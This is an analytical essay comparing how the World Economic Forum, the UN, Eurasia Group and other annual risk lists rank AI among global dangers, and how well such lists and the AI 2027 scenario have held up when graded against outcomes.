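How the list is divided into items affects the ranking as much as what the items are called. If the Forum combined AI with misinformation, and the people who chose either one chose the combined item, it would get about 11 per cent and come third. Adding cyber insecurity would bring it to about 14 per cent, level with armed conflict. A category called "harmful uses of information technology" would be about as natural as "state-based armed conflict", and it would move AI from the bottom of the top ten to near the top.

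### Multipolarity without multilateralism

One section of the Forum's report describes a world with several centres of power and weak common institutions. In this world, governments turn to tariffs and sanctions because they think the rules are failing, which makes the rules fail faster. Governments now bring about a third as many disputes to the World Trade Organization as they did before its appeals body stopped working in 2019. Recent sanctions have targeted AI and chips, among other sectors. For the near future, the Forum recommends "coalitions of the willing", groups of countries that make progress where all countries together cannot.

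A separate section, "AI at large", covers what AI could do to jobs, societies and military affairs over the next decade. The Forum discusses the retreat from multilateralism mostly over two years and the dangers of AI over ten. Together, the two sections imply that governments would have to negotiate rules for AI in the years when they are least willing to cooperate. Respondents do expect some relief later, as geoeconomic confrontation is the only one of the 33 risks with a lower severity score over ten years than over two.

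The survey also asked what the political environment for cooperation on global risks would look like in ten years, and the Forum offered four answers. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents expected a multipolar or fragmented order in which powers contest, set and enforce regional rules. Another 14 per cent expected a world split between two superpowers, 12 per cent a new order led by a superpower other than the United States, and 6 per cent a revived order led by the United States. The majority view fits CFR's finding that most of its respondents expect AI governance to remain fragmented in 2035. However, the Forum's survey had no suitable option for someone who expected strong common institutions without a dominant country.

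The Forum reports the 68 per cent as an increase of four points from a year earlier, but it had also changed the first option from "continued or reinvigoration" of the US-led order to "reinvigoration" alone. This made the option harder to choose for anyone who believed that the order had never ended, which could account for some or all of the increase.

### The UN's list

The United Nations published its second *Global Risk Report* on 15 September 2026, with survey answers from 1,300 people in 155 countries. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Respondents rated how likely and how severe each of 28 risks was, when it might occur and how well international institutions could handle it.

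The United Nations (2024) chose the 28 risks for its first edition by reviewing more than 40 existing risk reports, collecting over 100 candidates from them and from consultations, and assessing the candidates case by case. It grouped AI with other frontier technologies in one item and listed "technology-driven power concentration" separately. The UN's AI item is therefore broader than the Forum's, and the two items' ranks are not directly comparable.

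The UN ranks risks by importance, which combines likelihood and severity. This avoids some of the ambiguity in the Forum's question, where respondents have to decide whether to include likelihood when they rate severity. In the first edition, AI was 17th with a score of 31.0 and power concentration 19th with 30.8. Scores on the whole list ran from 23.4 to 37.2, but the risks from 14th to 20th place were all within 1.3 points of each other, so the order in the middle of this list is no more reliable than on the Forum's.

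The United Nations reports that concern about AI and about the concentration of power rose sharply between the two editions. In the first, AI was among the ten most important risks only for respondents in parts of Asia and North Africa. By 2026, AI-related risks had also entered the top ten in Europe and North America. The UN's results on timing also differ from the Forum's. In the UN's first survey, 42 per cent thought that the harm from AI and frontier technologies would begin between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period. Someone who expects the harm to begin by 2031 can still consistently give AI a low rating for the next two years, so the Forum's two-year and ten-year ratings may hide an expectation that serious trouble will start around 2030.

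Respondents consider international institutions least prepared for technological dangers. Of the 28 risks, power concentration ranks 22nd for preparedness and AI 24th, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). In the first edition they ranked 23rd and 21st. AI's fall of three places may mean little, because both risks and geoengineering disasters had the same rounded score of 4.1 in that edition. The individual ratings are more informative. Respondents had less confidence in institutions' ability to identify risks from AI, which they rated 4.2, than in their ability to identify risks overall, which averaged 4.7. They rated institutions about average for reducing and mitigating the harm from AI.

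In the UN's network of causes, respondents identified 705 connections between 28 risks, out of a possible 756 (28 × 27) if each direction counts separately. Almost every possible connection was named by at least one respondent, so the number of connections in such a map reveals very little about how the risks are related, and only their strength is informative. The strongest ran from geopolitical tensions to large-scale war.

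The first UN report also turned its survey results into four scenarios to 2050, ranging from "Breakdown", in which cooperation collapses, to "Breakthrough", in which it is strong. In "Breakdown", the countries and companies with the best AI and satellite data protect themselves from climate disasters and use their advantage to gain power over others. In "Breakthrough", countries work together to end a worldwide cyber crisis within hours, and this success leads to cooperation on AI.

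These scenarios cannot show how much difference cooperation makes, because each one also starts with a different shock. In "Breakdown", ice shelves collapse, while in "Breakthrough", a network fails and countries fix it the same day. A fairer test would put the divided world and the cooperative one through the same cyber crisis. The UN also has an obvious interest in a story in which international cooperation succeeds, though that doesn't make the story wrong.

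Its news service also had trouble describing the second report. An article that allAfrica (2026) republished first says that large-scale war now tops experts' list of fears, up 16 places, and later that failure to act on climate change remains the most important risk overall. War rose 16 places in the ranking by imminence, which is how soon respondents expect it to affect a significant share of humanity. As with the Forum's AI item, the numbers are correct, but readers need to know which ranking they come from.

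### Two surveys of foreign policy experts

CFR's Preventive Priorities Survey, which has run since 2008, covers only possible conflicts and crises in the coming year. American foreign policy experts rate about 30 of them for likelihood and for impact on US interests, and CFR sorts them into three tiers. Unlike a single severity score, the two ratings show whether experts consider a conflict likely or only dangerous. But a civil war that kills hundreds of thousands can be placed in a low tier if the experts see little at stake for the United States. AI can appear on the list as part of a specific crisis, for instance as a tool in a cyberattack on the power grid, but a gradual loss of control over AI would be hard to include.

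The Atlantic Council's Global Foresight survey asks respondents what the world will look like in ten years, so their answers are closer to forecasts. In late 2025, 58 per cent of them expected AGI by 2036. This share is not a probability, because every respondent could have answered "yes" even if each thought AGI was only 55 per cent likely.

The same respondents were fairly optimistic about AI. Fifty-six per cent expected it to have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade, and 32 per cent expected a negative one. This is compatible with the Forum ranking AI 5th, since a technology can do more good than harm and still be one of the greatest dangers. Fourteen per cent chose job losses and economic disruption from technologies such as AI as the single biggest threat to global prosperity, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. The Forum combines job losses and loss of control of AI in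 one item, so the item's rank cannot show which one people fear.

### Who answers, and when

All four surveys mostly reach people with established careers. About half of the Forum's respondents and roughly three quarters of the Atlantic Council's were 50 or older. About three quarters of the Atlantic Council's respondents were men. Age affects the answers somewhat. In the Forum's survey, younger groups were more worried about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation, and respondents under 30 were especially concerned about the environment.

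Expertise probably matters more for AI. The Forum's respondents rate 33 risks, from inflation to infectious diseases, and nobody is an expert on all of them. An economist's view of AI counts as much as an AI researcher's. A survey limited to AI researchers would avoid this problem, but it could not rank AI against other dangers, because its respondents would know little about most of them.

Survey answers also depend on whether people are judging risks to the world or to their own country. The Forum separately asks more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment comes first in 27 countries, although it is only 13th in the two-year global ranking. People seem to think of jobs more often when asked about their own country, and of wars and trade disputes when asked about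 the world.

Recent news strongly influences the short-term rankings. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the Forum's two-year list after a year of tariff disputes. Biodiversity loss fell five places in the same list but stayed second in the ten-year list, which suggests that long-term ratings depend less on the headlines. In the UN survey, biological risks and new pandemics lost more importance than any other danger. The memory of Covid-19 had faded, but AI companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, which gives reason to doubt that the danger itself had declined.

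The survey answers are also months old by the time a list appears. The Forum published its ranking almost four months after its survey closed, and the UN took nearly five. Neither survey could reflect the June 2026 US order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, although the order might have made respondents outside the United States more worried about the concentration of power.

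### What perceptions can establish

The organisers claim less for their surveys than headlines suggest. The World Economic Forum writes that its report "does not offer predictions" and presents a range of possible futures to help leaders prevent or manage them. However, its overview of the method says that one part of the survey asked respondents to "predict the evolution" of the risk landscape. The UN report states that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk".

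These surveys are good evidence of what a group of influential people worries about. If the questions and the mix of respondents stay the same, they can also show large changes in those worries. The eight-place rise of geoeconomic confrontation is large enough to reflect a real change, but a move from 6th to 5th is too small. The surveys offer almost no evidence that one danger is objectively greater than another. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for severity ratings, just as nobody can for the positions on CFR's slider.

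The UN argues that perceptions still matter because they influence which problems governments act on, and that risks which attract less attention often get less funding. This is a good reason to take AI's ranks seriously. A minister who shares the typical respondent's view would see AI as a problem for the 2030s, to be dealt with after wars and tariffs. But if a treaty on frontier AI took half as long as the 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments would have to start negotiating by about 2029 to have it before 2036, even though respondents rank AI near the bottom for most of the time until then.

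## Annual risk lists built from analysts' judgement

Some annual risk lists come from a few named analysts rather than a survey of a thousand people. The best known is Top Risks, which the consultancy Eurasia Group publishes in early January. It ranks ten dangers for the year ahead and gives reasons for each, including its concerns about AI. Top Risks has rewritten its technology entry every year since 2022, and the latest version assumes there are no common rules.

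### How Eurasia Group makes its list

Ian Bremmer, the firm's founder and president, and Cliff Kupchan, its chairman, write the report. A staff writer at GZERO Media, the firm's media company, disclosed in *Eurasia Group's Top Risks for 2023* (2023) having also contributed to the reports for 18 years. When Eurasia Group (2026) announced its latest list, it did not explain who proposes the candidate risks, how many it considers or how it settles disagreements.

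In a video quoted by AlterNet, Bremmer said that Eurasia Group ranks risks by "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether", and that every risk must have global implications. The firm's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) defines the list as a forecast of the political risks "most likely to play out" during the year, which suggests that likelihood matters most. The press release calls the same ten items the "biggest threats", which suggests impact. Bremmer's description fits the entries best. For example, the use of rivers as weapons ranked tenth for 2026, although the firm conceded that there might be no single crisis that year.

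The firm does not say how it combines the three criteria. Suppose analysts rate each criterion from 1 to 10. A war that closes a shipping route gets 9 for impact, 2 for likelihood and 5 for imminence, and a wave of harmful chatbots gets 4, 6 and 5. If the analysts add the ratings, the war ranks first by 16 to 15. If they multiply them, the chatbots rank first by 120 to 90. Bremmer and Kupchan may not use numbers, but they still have to decide how far a higher likelihood can make up for a smaller impact.

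The one-year horizon also lowers the ranking of dangers that take longer to arrive. If "likelihood" means the chance that something happens in 2026, an AI system that escapes human control in 2030 scores zero, and also ranking by imminence counts the delay twice. The World Economic Forum avoids this problem by asking separately about the next two years and the next ten.

Eurasia Group's overview and summaries of the ten risks for 2026 give neither scores nor probabilities, though some contain verbal forecasts, for instance that President Trump's "political revolution" is more likely to fail than succeed. The full report, *Top Risks 2026* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2026), does include a chart that scores actions of the Trump administration by how far they break with norms and weaken checks on the president. A similar chart for the ten risks would show how close each risk is to the next in the ranking.

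As of early December 2026, Eurasia Group has not yet published its list for 2027.

### Red herrings and regional supplements

Each report also names a few "red herrings", widely feared risks that the firm does not expect to cause serious trouble that year. For 2026 they include a further escalation of Trump's trade war. Bremmer and Kupchan accept that Trump still prefers to act alone but argue that he has less economic leverage than before and knows it. The press release also lists conflict between the United States and China as a red herring. That judgement covers only 2026, so it does not contradict CFG's *Arms race* scenario, in which the two countries fight in 2028.

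A red herring can be a real danger that the firm expects later, so the term does not mean "harmless". One for 2025 was the idea that Trump would fail. In GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer explains the 10 Top Risks of 2025* (2025), Bremmer expected Trump's foreign policy to weaken American alliances over time but thought Trump would probably have more successes than failures in 2025.

Red herrings are closer to forecasts than most of the ranked entries, because the firm commits to saying that something will not happen. They also reveal a little about risks outside the top ten, but a danger missing from both lists could rank 11th or 50th.

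For 2026, Eurasia Group published supplements on what the risks mean for governments and businesses in Brazil, Canada, Europe and Japan. In the European supplement, the firm selects the risks that matter most for the region and expects the political upheaval in the United States to affect the EU especially strongly (Eurasia Group, 2026). The supplements apply an existing list to each place, so a danger that matters greatly to Brazil but little elsewhere would not be on the list.

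### The entries before "Ungoverned AI"

Between 2022 and 2026, the technology entry fell from second place to eighth, but its subject also changed.

| Year | Rank | Entry | Main actors | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022** | 2 | Technopolar World | Big technology companies | Companies control digital space but govern it badly |
| **2023** | 3 | Weapons of Mass Disruption | Technology companies, autocrats and demagogues | Profitable tools also help to undermine democracy |
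| **2024** | 4 | Ungoverned AI | Governments and AI companies | Rules fall behind the technology |
| **2025** | 8 | AI unbound | AI developers and permissive governments | Regulation gets lighter and cooperation falters |
| **2026** | 8 | AI eats its users | AI companies and their investors | Companies need revenue and face few limits |

Eurasia Group's *Technopolar world* (2022) treated AI as only part of a broader argument about power. It described a digital space in which a handful of companies, rather than governments, make and enforce the rules, and it listed biased algorithms alongside hacking, online mobs and conspiracy theories. According to GZERO Media's *The technopolar world*, the companies had not developed the ability to govern the spaces they had created, and their struggle with governments over control encouraged disinformation and fuelled the rivalry between the United States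 and China. The danger arose because governments lacked the means to exercise their right to rule and the companies used their own power poorly.

The next list came out a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT and made AI much more prominent. Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) argued that the United States had become the main exporter of tools that undermine democracy, an unintended but direct result of how American companies made money. It said AI would reduce trust within societies, help demagogues and authoritarian rulers, and disrupt businesses.

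The 2023 argument also depended on who controlled the companies. In GZERO Media's *Aging autocrats and tech bros* (2023), Bremmer compared the people in charge of a few technology companies with Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Iran's Ali Khamenei. None of them faced effective checks or took much expert advice, so they were prone to huge mistakes. This cause is different from the profit motive and needs a different remedy. A stronger board could restrain a reckless founder but would do little about a harmful product that makes money.

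### "Ungoverned AI" and its four causes

For 2024, the firm turned from the harm done by AI to the failure of the rules meant to prevent it. The previous year had been unusually busy. The United States, China and most of the G20 had signed the Bletchley Park declaration on AI safety, the EU had agreed on its AI Act, and leading American companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eurasia Group (2024) nevertheless expected governance to fall behind, for four reasons:

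- **Politics**: governments would agree only on what all of them could accept and what companies did not see as a threat to their business.
- **Inertia**: leaders would turn to wars and the economy once AI was no longer new, and only a major crisis would bring them back.
- **Defection**: as AI became more valuable, governments and companies would abandon their non-binding promises or refuse to make any.
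- **Technological speed**: new models would appear faster than anyone could write rules for them.

Eurasia Group's points about politics and defection are hard to reconcile, because companies gain little by breaking a rule that negotiators have weakened until no company minds it. Both points can hold only if the rule becomes more expensive to follow later. For example, a company might happily agree to test its models before release, then regret it when a month's delay costs a billion dollars. Eurasia Group suggests this order of events, since it expects defection to grow as the benefits of AI become obvious.

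The firm wrote that capabilities were doubling about every six months, "three times faster than Moore's law". It did not say how it measured capability, so the claim is less precise than it looks. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which is easy to count. The comparison works if that number doubles every 18 months. Transistor counts would then grow about 1.6-fold in a year, and capabilities fourfold.

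The firm expected two dangers to stand out in 2024. One was disinformation, in a year when countries with four billion people were holding elections. The other was proliferation, with more states and companies acquiring advanced AI and rogue actors using open-source models to help develop weapons. The case for common rules is much stronger for proliferation, because a government can require political advertisers in its own country to label fake videos but cannot recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded.

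At the end of "Ungoverned AI", the firm wrote that AI "may or may not have a disruptive impact" on markets or geopolitics in 2024, but that sooner or later it would. This is a reasonable warning, but it is almost impossible to refute as an entry on a one-year list, because a calm year would fit it as well as a chaotic one.

### "AI unbound" and the limits that remained

A year later, Eurasia Group (2025) acknowledged that some governance efforts had succeeded, including those of the EU, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but thought they would fail to keep pace without lasting support from governments and companies. In 2024 the firm had described governments as trying to regulate and falling short, but it now expected most of them to choose lighter regulation and international cooperation to falter. It also expected new models that could act on their own and copy themselves.

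The firm argued that, with rules so weak, only shortages of data, computing power, energy or funding would constrain developers. Such shortages are a poor substitute for rules because they slow safe and dangerous work alike. A shortage of electricity delays a model that designs medicines as much as one that designs weapons. A company short of computing power might also cut safety tests first, since they do not make its product more capable.

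Rules and physical limits are also less distinct than the firm implies, because governments can create shortages. American export controls restrict China's computing power, and a city that refuses permission for a data centre restricts the computing power of the company that wanted to build it.

### "AI eats its users" and the need for revenue

In the 2026 list, the lack of agreed rules became background to the AI entry, which is about what companies will do without them. Bremmer and Kupchan write in their introduction that the AI boom comes with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination", a line that Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) quoted on the day of publication.

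Eurasia Group's *AI eats its users* (2026) argued that AI companies would be under pressure to find revenue quickly. It reported that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and expected a revolution, but only about 10 per cent of American firms used it to produce goods and services. The best models were brilliant at some tasks but unreliable at others, which made them hard to use where mistakes have serious consequences. Without guardrails, some companies would copy social media's business models and exploit their users faster and on a larger scale than social media had. The firm feared that people would think less for themselves and spend less time with each other.

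In 2025 the firm treated a lack of money as something that could hold developers back, but in 2026 it described the need to justify past investment as pushing them towards harmful products. Both can be true, because a company running out of money may train fewer large models and also try to get more revenue from its existing users.

A company under revenue pressure could charge businesses more, cut its spending or sell itself to a richer rival instead of resorting to exploitation. The firm's argument is most convincing for companies that depend on free consumer chatbots, because they earn more if people spend longer with the product. It is weaker for a company that mainly sells coding tools, whose customers want to finish their work and leave.

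The phrase "unconstrained by guardrails" also goes too far, given liability law and the EU's power to fine developers. More importantly, Eurasia Group has moved from proliferation to consumer harm, where common international rules matter much less. A country can ban a manipulative chatbot within its borders without anyone else's agreement, but a national ban cannot protect it from a dangerous model that a foreign company releases to the world.

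The firm explicitly sets superhuman machines aside when it discusses the near term, in effect treating them much as it treats a red herring, as a fear for a later year. Its own one-year claim is narrower than the title suggests, because companies can adopt a harmful business model in a few months, while a decline in people's ability to think would take much longer to appear.

### What the fall from fourth to eighth means

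In 2025 the firm predicted more powerful AI models, weaker regulation and growing damage. This suggests that it had not become less worried about AI, although it ranked the risk eighth that year, down from fourth in 2024.

The list ranks risks against each other, so a risk can grow and still drop in rank. Suppose AI's underlying score rose from 60 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. If three risks stayed above it and four others jumped from below 60 to above 65, AI would fall from fourth to eighth. Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 gave the analysts several new worries of this kind.

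Part of the old entry had also moved to the top of the 2025 list, as "The G-Zero wins". Bremmer uses "G-Zero" to describe a world in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to lead. In *Top Risks 2025*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) expected this lack of leadership to create power vacuums and make accidents and conflict more likely. It also explains, in general terms, why states fail to agree on rules for AI, so the firm's greatest concern was a broader version of the problem in its AI entry.

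AI's unchanged rank in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the entry's subject changed. The 2025 entry covers increasingly autonomous models under weak regulation, and the 2026 entry covers companies that exploit their users. AI is also part of the second-ranked risk for 2026, "Overpowered", which concerns China's lead in batteries, electric vehicles and other technologies that run on electricity. The firm argues in that entry that the United States may build the best models while China wins the market by powering and using AI on a larger scale. If Bremmer and Kupchan had combined the AI risks into one entry, it might have ranked well above eighth.

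The ranks 2, 3, 4, 8 and 8 therefore do not measure how worried the firm was about one danger over five years. The text of the entries is better evidence, and it shows that Bremmer and Kupchan lost confidence in international rules between 2024 and 2026.

### Lists from The Economist and EY

The Economist's yearly preview also depends on editorial judgement. Its editor, Tom Standage, draws on the magazine's journalists and section editors and on its research arm, the Economist Intelligence Unit, according to IESE Insight's *10 world trends from The Economist’s Tom Standage*. His ten trends for 2027, published on 17 November 2026, include a backlash against AI. Fayn's *The Economist'e göre 2027'ye damga vuracak 10 gelişme* (2026) also lists the future of AI investment among the things to watch. NewsFlix's *Diese 10 Trends werden unsere Welt im Jahr 2027 kennzeichnen* (2026), a German version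 of the list, describes growing public scepticism about rapid technical change driven by investors.

Standage's list also covers slimming drugs and space technology, so it is a list of subjects expected to matter, not only of dangers. Eurasia Group's "AI eats its users" describes people mostly as victims who become more dependent on chatbots, whereas the backlash on Standage's list requires them to notice the problem and resist. Resistance could lead to the national rules that Eurasia Group finds missing. It could also make governance more fragmented if voters in one country demand limits on data centres and voters in another demand a ban on AI companions for children.

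The consulting and accounting firm EY explains more of its selection process than Eurasia Group does. EY's *2022 Geostrategic Outlook* defines political risk as the probability that political decisions, events or conditions will affect the performance of a company, a market or an economy, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. EY began its search for that year's ten developments by scanning every region of the world for geopolitical, national, regulatory and societal risks.

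Under this definition, an entry on AI can mean the opposite of what it means on another list. EY would clearly count a strict new law on frontier models as a political risk, because it would affect AI companies' profits. The risk Eurasia Group saw in 2024 was that no such law would work. Publishing a definition and a procedure lets readers notice this difference, but they still can't check why one development made the final ten and another did not.

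### Clients, headlines and reputations

Eurasia Group makes money by helping clients deal with political instability, and Top Risks advertises that service. The firm launched the 2026 list with a press conference and a public livestream. In 2022 it worked with the accounting firm KPMG to analyse how that year's risks could trigger one another, and KPMG's *Top risks bottom line for business 2022* (2022) presents the analysis as guidance for companies. Predicting a quiet year would give companies a reason to spend less on Eurasia Group's advice.

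Eurasia Group uses dramatic language. *The Top Risks of 2023* (2023) called that year's risks the most dangerous in the firm's 25 years, and the 2026 report calls 2026 a "tipping point year". This does not prove that the firm exaggerates, because a major war was already under way in Europe when 2023 began. The firm also plays down some risks by listing "red herrings", which are fears it tells clients to ignore. It says in a press release that private interests do not influence its analysis, but the release does not name its clients, so readers cannot tell from it whether they include AI companies.

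An annual list also needs new material. The World Economic Forum has kept a single item for the adverse outcomes of AI since 2024, while Eurasia Group has given its AI risk a new title and argument every year. The 2023 title, which ChatGPT wrote (GZERO Media, 2023), was itself a small publicity stunt. Some of the changes follow real events, such as the spread of chatbots and the turn towards lighter regulation. But a firm that repeated "Ungoverned AI" three years running would get less attention, even if the lack of rules remained the main problem.

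Bremmer is known for the idea of a G-Zero world, and he may also be too quick to see new events as proof of it. His firm had warned of such a world for more than a decade before declaring in 2025 that it had arrived. He was also a member of the UN's advisory group on AI when the 2024 entry recommended a global scientific panel as a useful first step. His membership, which the entry disclosed, gave him inside knowledge and a personal interest in the outcome.

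A public reputation can also make authors more careful, because readers know whom to blame for a wrong forecast and the firm reviews its past lists each year. Nobody can hold the Forum's respondents responsible in the same way.

Having only two lead authors also makes the list quicker to produce. US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and the list published two days later already took this into account. The Forum's ranking appeared on 14 January and was based on answers that were months old. Such a delay matters for AI, where a new model can change the debate within weeks.

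The greatest advantage is that readers can disagree with a particular step. Someone who doubts "AI eats its users" can accept that AI companies need revenue but deny that they will exploit their users to get it. A severity score has no such steps to dispute, but a survey can show how far its respondents disagree. Eurasia Group's finished list doesn't show whether any of its analysts thought AI belonged in first place or well outside the top ten.

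## How well scenarios and risk lists have held up

Eurasia Group gave no probability for "Ungoverned AI", fourth on its risk list for 2024, and CFG gave none for any of its ten endings, so no outcome could contradict them. One can still check whether such works pointed in the right direction, and some of their authors have tried.

### From a vague claim to a scored forecast

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts, which give a probability of rain for a specific place and day. Geopolitical claims rarely give a probability for such a specific event. When Eurasia Group expected international cooperation on AI to falter in 2025, it gave no probability and did not explain what would count as faltering.

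To score such a claim, someone has to turn it into a dated question with a rule for settling it. One example is "On 30 November 2026, will the United States and China still have no legally binding agreement that limits the development of frontier AI?" The answer is yes unless both governments have published a signed text that fits this description. A forecaster who said 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it is no. The answer was yes, so the score is 0.04. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 either way.

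The rule for judging a forecast matters as much as its probability. "Cooperation falters" could also mean that the two governments start no new official talks on AI during 2026. They agreed on a standing dialogue in September, so cooperation did not falter under that rule, and the same 80 per cent forecast scores 0.64. Someone who wrote only that cooperation would falter can choose afterwards whichever rule makes the forecast look better.

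The Brier score also gives forecasters an incentive to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 60 per cent but says 80 to sound decisive. If the belief is right, the average score is 0.28 (0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64), which is worse than the 0.24 for saying 60 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). A consultancy may have an incentive to overstate its confidence, because clients remember bold forecasts.

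A ranking of risks allows only a weak test. Ten ranked risks make 45 pairs, and someone could count the pairs in which the higher-ranked risk did more damage. A random order would get about half right. But this requires a common measure of damage for a war, a trade dispute and a harmful chatbot. Nobody seems to have published such a count for Eurasia Group's list or the World Economic Forum's.

### Eurasia Group's reviews of its own lists

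GZERO Media, the firm's own outlet, looks back at the list each year before the next one appears, so the reviewers are not independent.

GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* says that AI distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan. It describes the technology as still in its infancy and expects far greater disruption later, which it says Elon Musk's influence on Donald Trump makes more likely. Much like the original entry, "Ungoverned AI", it presents the danger as real and still to come, but it does not address whether regulation faltered or models escaped control, which were the entry's main claims.

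GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* is more candid about "AI unbound". It calls this the hardest of the ten risks to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view, and says the forecast "may have been a bit early". In support, it cites China's success in getting Washington to allow chip exports and the Communist Party's ability to keep AI from disrupting its politics. Neither has much to do with the firm's prediction that most governments would choose light regulation and play down cooperation, so the firm may have marked itself down for a claim it did not make. Its actual prediction looks fairly good, at least for the United States, where the Trump administration revoked the reporting rules for large models in January 2025.

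The firm admits some clear misses outside AI. It ranked a breakdown between the United States and China third among its risks for 2025, and GZERO Media calls this the least accurate prediction of the year, because both governments backed away from direct conflict. The firm also expected the dollar to strengthen, but it fell, and overestimated how much Trump's policies would harm an economy supported by AI investment. It counts its warning about Iran's weakness among its best predictions.

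Without a rule for settling each claim, even one firm can count the same event in two ways. The expected ceasefire in Ukraine never came. The item-by-item review still counts the Russia entry as an "easy call" because Russia became more aggressive towards NATO countries, but Bremmer's short look back (GZERO Media, 2025) lists the missing ceasefire among the report's shortcomings.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions that the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The writers gave no probabilities, so their record shows how often they were right but not how well they judged their own uncertainty. If they were certain every time, their average Brier score on the 56 clear outcomes would be 23 ÷ 56 = 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving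 every prediction a 50 per cent chance. If they thought each prediction had about an even chance, they were well calibrated.

### Pandemics before 2020

The best-known test of the annual risk lists was the COVID-19 pandemic, not a development in AI. The World Economic Forum released its 2020 edition on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan (Knutson, 2020, *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*). Respondents had ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood (StrategicRISK, *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*). Their main worries for 2020 were "economic confrontations" and "domestic political polarization" (World Economic Forum, 2020, summary).

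Concern about pandemics had been higher in earlier years. StrategicRISK reports that infectious disease ranked second for impact in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic, and never otherwise made the top five. Knutson says that pandemics were also in the top five for severity in 2007 and 2008. By either account, that concern had faded by 2020. In the next edition, infectious diseases ranked first for impact, according to GARP's *World Economic Forum Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many*.

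The World Economic Forum defended its record in *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) by pointing out that it had highlighted the risk of a pandemic since 2006. The text accompanying its risk ranking also warned that health systems were unprepared. But people use a ranking to decide what to deal with first, and this one moved pandemics up after outbreaks and down between them. Børge Brende, then the Forum's president, blamed the "human nature to feel most threatened by what feels closest". One pandemic does not prove that the low rank for likelihood was wrong, since unlikely events do happen, but the changes in rank suggest that the ranking follows recent experience more than it anticipates future risks.

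Eurasia Group's list of ten risks for 2020, published on 6 January, did not include a pandemic. The firm issued a revised "Coronavirus Edition" in March.

AI could follow the same pattern. In early 2021, the Forum's respondents expected "adverse technological advances" to become a critical threat in five to ten years (between 2026 and 2031). Five years later, AI still ranked far higher as a risk over ten years than over two. The two items are not identical, but respondents seem to place the danger about as far in the future as before. If a serious AI accident happened in 2027, AI would probably top the next list, but its rise would be weak evidence of how the risk had changed.

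### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* states "predictive accuracy" as its goal, so it is fair to check how accurate it has been. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland argues that the scenario's specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

The first grading of AI 2027 came in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to reach their estimate.

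| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025** | 85% | 74.5% |
| **Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| **Leading company valued at $500 billion** | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| **Leader's advantage over other US companies in late 2025** | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
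| **China's lag behind the best US models in mid-2026** | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| **China merges its AI projects under state direction** | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The bug-fixing score started at 72 per cent, so it made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Some other results are less clear. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted in one version of the group's forecast but 0.66 times the pace in another, which the group had drawn incorrectly on a published graph. The estimated effect of AI on software research fell far behind the forecast, largely because the group lowered its estimate of the effect's starting level. An *AI 2027* author explained this in a reply to criticism at Second Thoughts, and conceded that it was unclear how best to handle such a change in the calculation.

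By August the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70 to 90 per cent, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power as out of date. The benchmark results had been among the slowest, so part of the rise may come from this change rather than from faster progress. An outside grader with a fixed list of questions would avoid this problem. The group deserves credit for publishing its spreadsheet and naming its worst miss, a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI.

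The pace figures cover almost none of the politics, which matters most for a world without common rules. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that China's turn to state-run AI research "has not yet happened". The companies' security is also worse than in the scenario. The race among American companies is closer than predicted, which is why the group's sequel puts rivals one month apart. The failed treaty talks and the committee's decision about Agent-4 are set in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

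### How the dates moved

The group has revised its dates several times since publishing the story. It tracks the "automated coder", the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and the abilities of new coding agents. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

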